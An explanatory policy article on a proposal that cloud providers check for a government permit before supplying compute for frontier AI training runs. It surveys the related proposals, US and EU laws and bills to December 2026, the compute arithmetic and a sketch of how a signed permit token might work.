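# Government permits that compute providers check before supplying frontier-scale AI training

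## What would it mean to check a permit before supplying compute?

A compute permit check is a proposed rule for governing advanced AI. It would bar a firm that rents out AI chips from supplying more than a set amount of computing power for training a model until the customer shows that a government has approved that particular training run.

Suppose a developer asks a cloud company for 32,500 networked Nvidia H100 chips for the next 90 days. The company has dealt with the developer for years, holds its registration papers and knows who owns it, so they would ordinarily only have to agree on a price and a start date. Under the permit rule, before supplying the chips, the company must also ask the developer for the government's permit for this training run and check that it is genuine and covers the amount of compute ordered. If the government has refused the permit or has not yet decided,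 the company must not supply the chips.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a long paper on what cloud companies could do for AI regulation, discusses this idea in a few sentences. It suggests that a law could require providers to withhold compute above a threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained the relevant approvals. The paper offers its scheme as a conceptual model for debate, not a blueprint ready for use, and leaves most of the detail open. Here, a *run permit* means the government's legal approval for one specified training run. An *authorization token* is a digitally signed, computer-checkable proof that the permit exists and is still in force.

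### The developer, the provider and the regulator

The developer designs and trains the model. The compute provider supplies large numbers of AI chips, usually by renting out access to its data centres. The regulator judges whether a training run is safe and decides whether it may go ahead. The provider only has to recognise a valid approval and compare it with the order. Heim and colleagues compare this to aviation, where airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding on grounds set by the state.

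All this depends on large training runs passing through few hands. Training a frontier model takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips, and with current methods, according to Heim and colleagues, those chips have to sit in the same place. A building full of them, with the power and cooling to match, costs so much up front that developers often rent, and economies of scale have thinned out the firms they can rent from. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks AI hardware, has OpenAI and Anthropic owning very little of what they use and renting from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab draw on their parent companies' own chips, so there the developer and the provider belong to one company. (Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to such in-house supply.)

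A provider that rents out compute can also restrict or end a customer's access at any stage, whereas a chip exporter cannot take chips back or control their use. Egan and Heim (2023) draw this contrast in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* and call the provider a "natural checkpoint" for rules that a compute threshold triggers.

A small number of providers can still have many large customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half. A provider that watched only the best-known developers would miss much of the capacity that someone could use to train a large model.

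### How much is 10^26 operations?

*Compute* means the computing power used to train or run a model. It is measured in *operations*, which are single arithmetic calculations such as a multiplication or an addition, and often abbreviated as FLOP, for floating-point operation. A chip's performance is a rate, in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, so the rate corresponds to the car's speed. Permit rules concern the total, and a small cluster running for a year can perform as many operations as a large one running for a month.

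A *training run* is the process, lasting weeks or months, in which many chips together produce a model from a large body of data. Where it begins and ends is partly a matter of convention. Estimates of training compute usually count only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which the model learns from broad data, and leave out trial runs and later refinement. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A permit would have to specify which of these activities it covers, or a developer could stay within its approval by relabeling part of the work.

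The *threshold* is the amount of compute above which a legal duty begins, and the figure of 10^26 operations recurs in American rules and bills. An estimate of the hardware this takes can start with the H100, a chip that performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training. Real runs fall well short of that peak because chips wait for data and for one another, so 40% of the peak is a reasonable assumption. A 90-day run lasts 7,776,000 seconds.

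32,500 chips × 989 × 10^12 operations per second × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.00 × 10^26 operations

The order in the example above is therefore almost exactly at the threshold. Reaching it takes about 38,000 chips at 34% efficiency, but only 13,000 at a theoretical 100%. Heim and colleagues give a higher figure of around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34%, but those chips would perform nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold the figure is meant to illustrate.

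The provider can make this calculation without looking inside the customer's work because it bills by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim note that chip-hours convert into operations. The example order comes to 70.2 million chip-hours. *Compute accounting* means estimating how many operations a customer could have used or did use. Billing records show only how many the customer could have used. At the chips' theoretical peak, the same rental would allow 2.5 × 10^26 operations, two and a half times the likely figure, so a workable rule would have to specify what efficiency the provider should assume. Counters on the chips and measurements of power draw can bring the estimate closer to actual use.

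An order of 32,500 H100s is modest for the biggest developers. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the order would be less than 2% of its fleet. If the whole fleet could work on one run at 40% efficiency, it would reach 10^26 operations in about 40 hours. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about five times as many operations. But strong models can also be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than that, and the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. It would take 3,250 H100s to reach that threshold in the same 90 days.

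### Four questions a provider could ask

A compute provider could check who the customer is, whether the developer has notified the government, whether the developer holds a licence, or whether the government has approved this training run. Policy papers often mention these checks together, but a provider could confirm any of the first three without learning whether the run has been approved.

A *know-your-customer check* (KYC), which compute policy borrows from banking, focuses on the customer's identity. Egan and Heim propose that the provider collect a company's proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and its tax number, identify its beneficial owners (the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it), and check all this against government registers. The provider would also ask in outline what the compute is for, watch for use that does not fit the answer,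 and report customers who match a high-risk profile, for instance because they appear on a US export blacklist. A request for far more compute than today's leading models needed would also count as a warning sign. KYC therefore gives the provider some information about the training run, but most of it comes from the customer's own description, which Egan and Heim concede may be difficult to verify.

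Notification is less demanding for everyone. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could require proof that the developer has told the government about a run above the threshold before giving it access to the chips. A receipt would be enough proof. The government would learn of the run in time to ask about it, but the run could start whether or not the government approved. With a licence, the government has at least assessed the company, perhaps including its security and safety procedures. Heim and colleagues list cutting off unlicensed developers among the measures a provider could enforce. However, a licence issued to the company rather than for a single run also covers whatever the company trains next.

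Approval of the run covers one project, with a stated amount of compute and a stated purpose. Suppose that a year later the same developer, having got its permit and trained its model on 32,500 chips, wants 65,000 chips for 150 days, enough at the same efficiency for about 3.3 × 10^26 operations. It has the same owners, and none of them is on any list. It has told the government what it plans, and its licence has two years left. But the old permit covered only the old run, and the regulator is holding up the new application because the developer has not shown that it can protect the finished model from theft. A provider that checks only identity, notification and licence would supply the chips, but one that must see approval for this run would refuse.

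### What approval of the run adds, and what it presupposes

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks work best against customers who should not have the compute at all, and they create records that investigators can use. The leading AI developers are well-known companies that would pass, so identity checks do little to address concerns about what those companies will train.

A run permit moves the decision to before the developer uses the compute, and it lets the regulator attach conditions. These might include a ceiling on operations, a security standard, or a test partway through with a duty to stop if the results are bad. The provider could enforce only some of them. It could enforce a ceiling easily because it already meters use. But at present it cannot verify whether the developer ran a required test, or which data it used, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues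 see some hope in confidential computing, in which the hardware certifies one fact about a job and keeps the rest private, but they add that nobody has fully validated these techniques in production. Until someone does, the regulator would have to check such conditions with the developer directly.

Providers can check for a permit before training starts because developers can estimate a run's compute in advance, unlike most things one would like to know about a model. Many contracts state the total compute at signing. Customers also buy more as they go, so Egan and Heim propose that providers keep a running count and begin their checks before a customer reaches the threshold. Providers could do the same for permits.

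The regulator has the harder job because it must judge a model that does not yet exist. It can predict some of what it needs to know. *Pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, and Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A forecast from loss therefore leaves out a stage that greatly affects what the finished model can do.

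A model's practical abilities improve less evenly with training compute than its loss does. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement until the answer is exactly right. They may well be correct, but the jumps would still matter to a regulator, because for many purposes (the article mentions car crashes) the all-or-nothing result is the important one. Refinements after training make abilities even harder to predict from compute. Many improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and a few as much as a twentyfold increase.

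The regulator would therefore mostly be judging the developer's preparations: how its last model behaved, what it forecasts for the next one, how it secures its systems, and what it commits to do if the forecast is wrong. This is weaker evidence than tests on a finished model, which favours approving training in stages rather than once at the start. A permit rule also gives the compute threshold a larger role than some advocates of thresholds propose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) would use the threshold to identify models for notification and closer scrutiny, then use evaluations and risk assessments to inform what happens next. Under a permit rule, training that reaches the threshold could not proceed until the regulator made a decision.

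### Approval to train and approval to release

Much of the current argument about licensing AI concerns the release of models, which comes after compute has been supplied for training. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) describes a voluntary framework, which the US government was completing in July 2026, for evaluating advanced models before their public release. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) was describing it as a de facto licensing system. A bill in Congress would act at both stages, by pausing advanced development until federal rules exist and then requiring federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

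A regulator deciding whether to approve a model's release can test the model itself, which removes most of the guesswork. But by then a thief can copy the model, and the developer can use it internally without releasing it. Approval to train comes early enough to prevent both, but the regulator has poorer evidence for the decision. The two approvals are separate, so a regulator could allow a training run and later refuse release after seeing the resulting model.

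The compute provider is also better placed to enforce a permit for training a model than one for running it once it is finished. Cutting off a customer's account is routine, but Heim and colleagues judge that a provider currently can't refuse to run one particular unapproved model without looking at the customer's code or data. To enforce a training permit, the provider needs to know who is ordering compute, how much they are ordering, and whether they intend to use it for training. They may not, because AI companies also rent the same chips to serve finished models to users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving models. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably identify large training jobs by signs such as steady chip use and little traffic with the outside internet, at least when the customer isn't trying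 to disguise them.

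## Who has proposed such permits, and does any law require them?

As of December 2026, none of the main American and European laws on advanced AI requires compute providers to check for a government permit before supplying chips for training, and most don't require government approval at all. The idea appears in policy papers and in model bills, which are complete draft statutes that advocacy groups write in the hope that a legislator will introduce them. Some proposals would require a regulator to approve training runs and others would require cloud companies to check their customers, but very few would require cloud companies to check for the regulator's approval.

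### From checking the customer to checking the approval

Egan and Heim started from a gap in American export controls. In 2023 the rules kept Chinese companies from buying advanced AI chips but not from renting the same chips through the cloud, and American providers did not have to verify their customers' identities. Egan and Heim's know-your-customer (KYC) scheme would also let the government make providers turn away "entities of concern", so providers would refuse some orders because of who the customer was. They presented KYC as groundwork for domestic safety rules that they expected to follow.

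The next year, Heim and seven colleagues, again including Egan, went beyond checking who the customer is and proposed that providers check whether the government had been notified or had given approval. A legal duty to withhold compute matters because a provider that demanded proof voluntarily could lose a very large order to a competitor that did not.

They also describe milder measures than refusing service. A provider could slow a customer's access or limit certain workloads until the approval arrives, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment while it investigates. It could also monitor large customers who say they are not training a model, to check whether that is true.

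Elsewhere the paper mentions pausing a run once its compute exceeds what "present approvals" permit. This implies that each approval states a ceiling, which is a large part of what a run permit would do. Heim and colleagues don't specify who would grant the approvals or on what evidence. They say the United States would still have to write rules on when a developer may have compute at a given scale, set up a formal channel between providers and regulators, and settle which decisions belong to government and which to industry. They suggest tying the power to stop runs to a wider system of developer licences and risk assessments, with a way to appeal.

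### The Center for AI Policy's two model bills

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote a much more detailed scheme. The group's *Release* (2024) announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a model bill that would create a federal agency to regulate advanced AI. *RTFB*, by the commentator thezvi, went through the bill section by section that spring.

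The bill sorts models into tiers of concern. A model trained with fewer than 10^24 operations starts in the lowest tier, where its developer needs no permission. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, just 325 H100s could reach that figure in 90 days. A model trained with 10^24 operations or more is normally of medium concern. Its developer must register a training plan in advance, stating the maximum compute, the model's purpose and where the training will happen, including any cloud service. The developer must then test the model every month. Models of high concern either have a capability that could pose major security risks or are at or very near the frontier of AI development. The developer needs permits only at this level. The bill leaves the agency to define a fourth tier, for models of extremely high concern.

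A high-concern model needs separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. A hardware permit covers one collection of chips, and a training permit covers one system. A developer has to apply again to add features that the training permit did not mention.

The training permit is close to a run permit. In its application, the developer describes the most capable system it intends to produce, explains why that would be safe, and predicts how the model's abilities will develop. The developer must also provide a plan for responding to surprises, including a complete halt, as well as a maximum compute budget and a schedule. A cloud company could easily compare the budget and schedule with an order for chips.

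The cloud company would have more trouble telling whether the customer needed a permit, because a trigger based on what a model can do is much harder for a provider to apply than one based on compute. Suppose a developer registers a run of 10^25 operations as medium-concern, and in the third month the model scores 80% on one of the benchmarks listed in the bill. The model now counts as high-concern, so the developer must stop and report. The cloud company sees chip-hours, which don't change with the test result, so it would depend on the developer or the agency to tell it that the customer now needed a permit. This matters less for the very largest runs, since a model near the frontier would probably count as high-concern from the start.

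As thezvi summarises it, the bill does not expressly require providers to check a customer's training permit. The agency would judge hardware permit applicants on their KYC and customer controls, cybersecurity and protection against physical theft. For model weights, the criteria include limiting access to people who hold the proper permits, but the summary gives no such criterion for chips. The agency could perhaps require the check itself, since it may attach precautions to a permit, but a later administrator could drop that requirement.

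The criminal penalties fall mainly on developers. Training a model after the agency has refused a permit is a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, while using or improving a frontier model without a permit is a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. thezvi objects that this gives developers a reason not to apply, because going ahead without applying risks a lighter sentence than going ahead after a refusal. A check by the provider would remove much of that advantage, at least for developers who rent compute, because a developer that had never applied would have no permit to show.

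The group's second proposal, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, replaced training permits with deployment permits (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Independent auditors would examine a developer's safeguards. A new federal office would then review the audit, and could demand more safeguards, before issuing a permit to deploy the model. Data centres would have to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and KYC. Cloud companies would therefore know their customers, but the permit would be issued only after the model had been trained.

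The 2025 bill also exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the example order of 32,500 chips for 90 days costs about $211 million, far below the limit. At that price, $1 billion would rent enough chips for nearly 5 × 10^26 operations. A provider that knows only its own invoices cannot tell how much a customer has spent elsewhere, so it would find a dollar limit harder to apply than a limit on operations.

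### Licences in plans for international control

Training approval is more common in plans for international agreements, which are mostly meant to prevent anyone from building an AI system that humans could not control. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such plans and verification studies. It found approval by an authority before training in four of them, know-your-customer (KYC) requirements for compute providers in two, and both in only one.

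That plan is *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, which aims to stop anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for 20 years. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the plan, also proposes, in a brief for governments, national regulators that would license frontier developers "before, during, and after development". The presence of both measures in the plan suggests that compute providers would have to check for approval, but doesn't establish it, because Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison records which measures a plan includes and not how they connect.

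Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a similar set of licences in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In one version, a regulator would license a certain amount of training, and the developer would need new permission to go beyond it. If each amount were small enough, the developer would have to renew its licence almost continuously. The hardware could enforce these licences, so the plan depends less on cloud companies to check them.

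The table below gives the thresholds and measures that Koopmanschap and Barten found in five of the plans. Three of these are less closely related to a permit check: a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025), which would ban much smaller training runs, a proposal for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), and a study of verification by Harack and colleagues (2025). The chip counts show how many chips are needed to reach each threshold in 90 days at 40% efficiency.

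| Plan | Licensing or monitoring begins | Prohibition begins | Approval before training | KYC by providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 operations (3,250 H100s) | 10^27 (325,000 H100s) | Yes | Yes |
| Aguirre | 10^25 (3,250 H100s) | 10^27 (325,000 H100s) | Yes | No |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 (about 3 H100s) | 10^24 (325 H100s) | Yes | No |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 (3,250 H100s) | No | Yes |
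| Harack and colleagues | None given | None given | Yes | No |

In the plans by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, a developer would need a licence for a training run between 10^25 and 10^27 operations and could not get one for a larger run. Providers would therefore have to refuse any order above the upper limit. A run twice as large as the largest known to Epoch AI would reach that limit.

Both plans also limit how fast a group of chips may calculate, so an order can meet the limit on total compute and still exceed the limit on speed. At peak, the 32,500 H100s in the example order perform about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second. Aguirre would require a licence from 10^18 operations per second and prohibit anything above 10^20, so the order would need a licence. Miotti and colleagues set the prohibition at 10^19. If that limit applies to the peak speed of a single cluster, their plan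 would ban the order, even though a run of 10^26 operations is small enough to license. The developer could still do the same training on about 10,000 chips, but it would take more than nine months. A provider would therefore have to check the size of the cluster as well as the total compute.

The lower speed limit in *A Narrow Path* applies to clusters as small as about 100 H100s, which have a combined peak speed of 10^17 operations per second. At 40% efficiency, a cluster that size would need almost eight years to perform 10^25 operations, so on its own it could hardly produce a model that the training threshold was meant to cover. A limit this low makes sense if the regulator is worried about several small clusters working together, but it would bring many more customers into the licensing system.

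### Access to chips as a reward for compliance

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes introducing training approval in stages. A company would first notify the government of a planned frontier run. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps in the form of a *safety case*, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Regulators already require safety cases for nuclear power plants. Eventually a regulator might have to approve particular runs in advance, as regulators do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A run should not go ahead unless the regulator was satisfied that the risks were low enough.

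Belfield would use companies' need for chips to make them take part. A company that rejected oversight could not build up the large concentration of advanced chips that a frontier run needs. This is close to withholding compute until a developer has approval, but the condition applies more to the company's stock of chips than to any single run. A company that complied while buying chips could later use them to train something the regulator disliked. Belfield would therefore have auditors of the largest data centres receive regular usage reports, and would have runs that broke the rules halted. Under a permit rule, a cloud company could refuse the new order before the run began.

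Belfield also disagrees with Koopmanschap and Barten about which way a threshold should move. Belfield treats 10^26 operations as a standard that should rise over time, so that it keeps affecting only a few frontier systems. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that thresholds will have to fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same dangerous capability with less compute. A rising threshold suits a regulator that wants to examine whichever models are the most advanced, but a regulator that wants to prevent a particular capability has to lower the threshold as that capability takes less compute to reach. IT之家 reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 10^26 operations, which counts against letting the figure rise. A permit rule written around 10^26 in 2024 would by now have missed many of the models it was presumably meant for.

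Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is voluntary, and Anthropic can end it without a permit. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That small effect is an argument for rules that bind Anthropic's competitors too, though a general pause or a cap on compute could do this as well as permits.

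### Executive Order 14110 and the cloud-customer rule

The United States came closest to involving cloud companies in the oversight of training in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Heim and colleagues explain that the order relied on two older statutes. Under the Defense Production Act, developers of large models had to report on their training, security and safety test results. Anyone who owned or was building a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second also had to report its existence and location. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over dealings with foreigners, cloud companies were to tell the Department of Commerce when a foreign customer used their services to train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

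Suppose the developer in the running example had ordered slightly more than 32,500 H100s, so that its run just exceeded 10^26 operations. If the developer was American, it would have had to report the run, and the cloud company would not. If the developer was foreign, the cloud company would have had to report the run. Neither company would have had to wait for government approval. The chips alone would not have counted as a large cluster, because their combined peak speed was only about a third of the reporting threshold, but the provider might have had to report them as part of a larger cluster.

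The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, published in January 2024, would have put the part about foreign customers into practice. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes and to identify beneficial owners by almost the same test that Egan and Heim had suggested. The checks would have covered every foreign customer, including those who only wanted to host a website. Critics called this ineffective against cyber threats and bad for privacy, and feared it would make American cloud companies less competitive.

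Under the order and the proposed rule, the government could have made a provider cut off an account, or a whole jurisdiction, but only where foreign customers had shown a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later. The government had no such power over American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted KYC to cover domestic developers too, partly so that the government could compare the provider's records with the developer's reports.

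President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. Another order that month, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, described certain existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and revoked them. The revocation did not by itself end the 2024 cloud-customer rule, which also rested on an earlier order about cybercrime, but the rule seems never to have become binding. In January 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer proposed a bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) to have the Secretary of Commerce introduce know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud companies, which would have been largely unnecessary if the 2024 rule were already in effect. The bill is also narrower, covering only specified foreign entities that use American data centres to train AI models.

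The same worry about foreign access that prompted Egan and Heim led to these measures and to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a set of export controls that the Trump administration withdrew that May. American policymakers have therefore developed ways to find out whether a cloud customer is foreign and dangerous, but have given little attention to whether an American customer's next model is safe.

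### Laws and bills in December 2026

The laws that address the safety of domestic models put their duties on the developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses *systemic risk*, meaning it could cause large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or of learning that it will reach it. A developer usually knows this when it plans the run, so the Commission may well hear of the model before training starts, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply to begin. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* notes that the Act also requires incident reports and a certain level of cybersecurity for the most powerful models. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, but this power applies to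 finished models.

The American state laws rely on public disclosure and reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the trade news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits may reveal that a company ignores its own safety procedures, but they don't require it to get approval before a training run, as a permit would.

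Federal bills have gone further, mostly by restricting the release of models. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the U.S. Senate. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The office could have taken up to 90 days to review a model before deployment, and could have prohibited deployment if the developer had not done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. This power would have been closer to a veto than a permit, because the office could have chosen not to review a model.

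The same bill included know-your-customer (KYC) standards that would have required cloud companies and chip sellers to collect each foreign customer's name, internet address, place of use and beneficial owners, and to report transactions that might threaten national security. The bill thus contained a compute threshold, a regulator that could refuse approval and a duty on cloud companies to check customers. But it did not task the new office with approving training runs, and the KYC standards did not cover American customers. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

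Of the more recent proposals, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which Cappelletti described, is stricter. It would pause advanced development, and during the pause no developer could obtain permission to train, so a cloud company would have no permit to check. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, is much less strict. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes it as a single federal baseline for frontier development, built on transparency and accountability standards, and does not list approval of training runs as part of it. Conner called the government's interventions over model releases in 2026 de facto licensing, but they came after training.

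| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Does it require government approval? | Does that come before training? | Must the provider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | No, only reports | – | No, but it was to report foreign customers' large runs |
| Cloud-customer rule of 2024 | Proposed, apparently never final | No | – | No, only identity checks and reports on foreign customers |
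| EU AI Act | In force | No, but notification from 10^25 operations | The notification may | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | – | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | – | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, but annual audits from 2028 | – | No |
| Romney's Senate bill | Lapsed | No, but the office could veto deployment | No | No, only identity checks on foreign customers |
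| Gottheimer's House bill | Proposed in January 2026 | No | – | No, only identity checks on specified foreign entities |
| Sanders's bill | Proposed | Yes, for deployment | No, but it would first pause development | No such duty reported |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | None described | – | None described |

Heim and colleagues' weaker proposal, in which the provider asks only for proof of notification, would be a fairly small addition to European law. Developers already have to notify the Commission when training reaches 10^25 operations, and a developer that orders that much compute for one run can hardly claim not to know that it will reach the threshold. The EU could require cloud companies to check for a receipt of the notification before they supply the chips. If it wanted to require approval as well, it would also have to give the Commission or another authority the power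 to refuse a training run, and decide what happens to an order while the authority is deciding.

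## How would a token work, from application to the end of the run?

None of these laws and proposals explains how a developer would prove to a cloud company that a government had approved its training run. The procedure below combines published components, most of them designed for other purposes, and uses inference to fill the gaps between them.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, comes closest to outlining the whole process. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would verify the notification before granting access to the chips. The brief says this is technologically feasible and could lead to licensing. It cites Heim and colleagues but does not explain how a provider would verify a notification, so it adds little to their evidence.

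Other sources supply the details. A study by the EU's Joint Research Centre sets out what a developer knows at each stage before training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count operations. The *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), from W3C, the consortium that sets technical standards for the web, covers signed digital documents. In the table, the *issuer* is the public authority that grants permits and signs tokens, normally the regulator.

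| Step | What happens | Published basis |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer describes the run | Joint Research Centre, on notifying the Commission |
| Review | The issuer checks the compute estimate and judges the risks | Joint Research Centre for the estimate; the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill for the risks |
| Grant | The issuer sets limits and conditions | The 2024 bill; Heim and colleagues for a limit on compute |
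| Signing | The issuer turns the permit into a token | W3C |
| Presentation | The developer sends the token to the provider | Heim and colleagues; UN Scientific Advisory Board |
| Check | The provider verifies the token and compares it with the order | W3C for the signature; none for the comparison |
| Release of chips | The provider opens access | Heim and colleagues |
| Metering | The provider counts operations | Heim and colleagues; European Commission |
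| Amendment | The issuer replaces the token | None |
| Revocation | The issuer cancels the token and the provider stops the run | Heim and colleagues for stopping the run; practice with website certificates for the cancellation |
| Closing report | The developer and the provider report final totals | Joint Research Centre for comparing estimates |

### Applying for 50,000 chips

Suppose that a developer wants to rent 50,000 H100s for 120 days, from 1 March to 28 June 2027. The Joint Research Centre and the Commission both use the same formula as the earlier estimate for 32,500 chips. At 40% of peak speed, it gives:

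50,000 chips × 989 × 10^12 operations per second × 0.40 × 10,368,000 seconds ≈ 2.05 × 10^26 operations

The Joint Research Centre puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60% of peak, which would give between 1.03 × 10^26 and 3.08 × 10^26 operations. Even the low end is above a threshold of 10^26, so the developer needs a permit.

By the Centre's account, a developer knows the most compute it could use and the model's approximate size 3 to 12 months before training. It chooses the architecture and the amount of data 1 to 3 months before, and tests the plan in small experiments 2 to 6 weeks before. It has a final configuration only in the last two weeks, which is when the Centre would have it notify the Commission. That is too late for a permit application, because the issuer would have almost no time to refuse. The developer could instead apply when it has chosen the architecture,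 and correct its figures after the experiments.

The application could contain the evidence that the Centre recommends for a notification: the number and type of chips for each phase of training, the expected efficiency, the method behind the estimate, the shortest and longest likely durations, and a timeline with milestones. The issuer could also ask the developer to predict the model's test scores, which the Centre mentions as a way to find out whether a developer understands what it is about to train.

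To check the compute estimate, the issuer can use a second formula that doesn't depend on the hardware. Training takes about six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number that the model uses at a given moment) for each piece of text. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 34 trillion pieces of text. (These pieces are also called tokens, but they are unrelated to authorization tokens.) Training would then take 2.04 × 10^26 operations, almost the same as the estimate from the hardware. Real estimates seldom agree this closely. When the Joint Research Centre compared the two methods using 23 pairs of estimates, they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A much larger gap would give the issuer a reason to ask what the developer had left out.

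The developer and the issuer also have to agree on which work counts. The European Commission counts compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer later throws away, but not evaluations of the model or experiments whose results are discarded. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would also exclude work done only to reduce risks to society. The Joint Research Centre advises against this because techniques that make a model safer often also make it more capable. Exclusions would be especially awkward under a permit rule because the provider can see that the chips are busy but not what they are working on. It would be simpler to count everything the developer does on the permitted chips and set the ceiling slightly higher to allow for it.

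### Where to set the ceiling

If the 50,000 chips ran at their theoretical peak for all 120 days, they would perform about 5.1 × 10^26 operations. The provider's billing records would show the same 144 million chip-hours as they would at 40% of peak.

The issuer could set the ceiling at 5.1 × 10^26, which the provider could enforce with its billing records alone, but the issuer would then be permitting a run two and a half times as large as the one it reviewed. If the ceiling were instead exactly 2.05 × 10^26, the size of the run it reviewed, and the provider's measurements were 10% too high, the provider would cut the developer off on about day 109, with 9% of the training still to do.

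A reasonable ceiling lies between these figures. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%. Adding the same margin to the planned total gives a ceiling of 2.67 × 10^26 operations, which the chips could reach only by averaging 52% of their peak throughout the period. The permit should also limit the developer to 144 million chip-hours, because the provider can enforce that limit even if its measurements of operations fail.

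An issuer that did not trust those measurements could rely on chip-hours alone, but it would have to assume that the chips ran at peak speed. To guarantee that the run stayed below 2.67 × 10^26 operations, it could then allow only about 75 million chip-hours, or 62 days on 50,000 chips. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, the developer would complete little more than half of its planned training.

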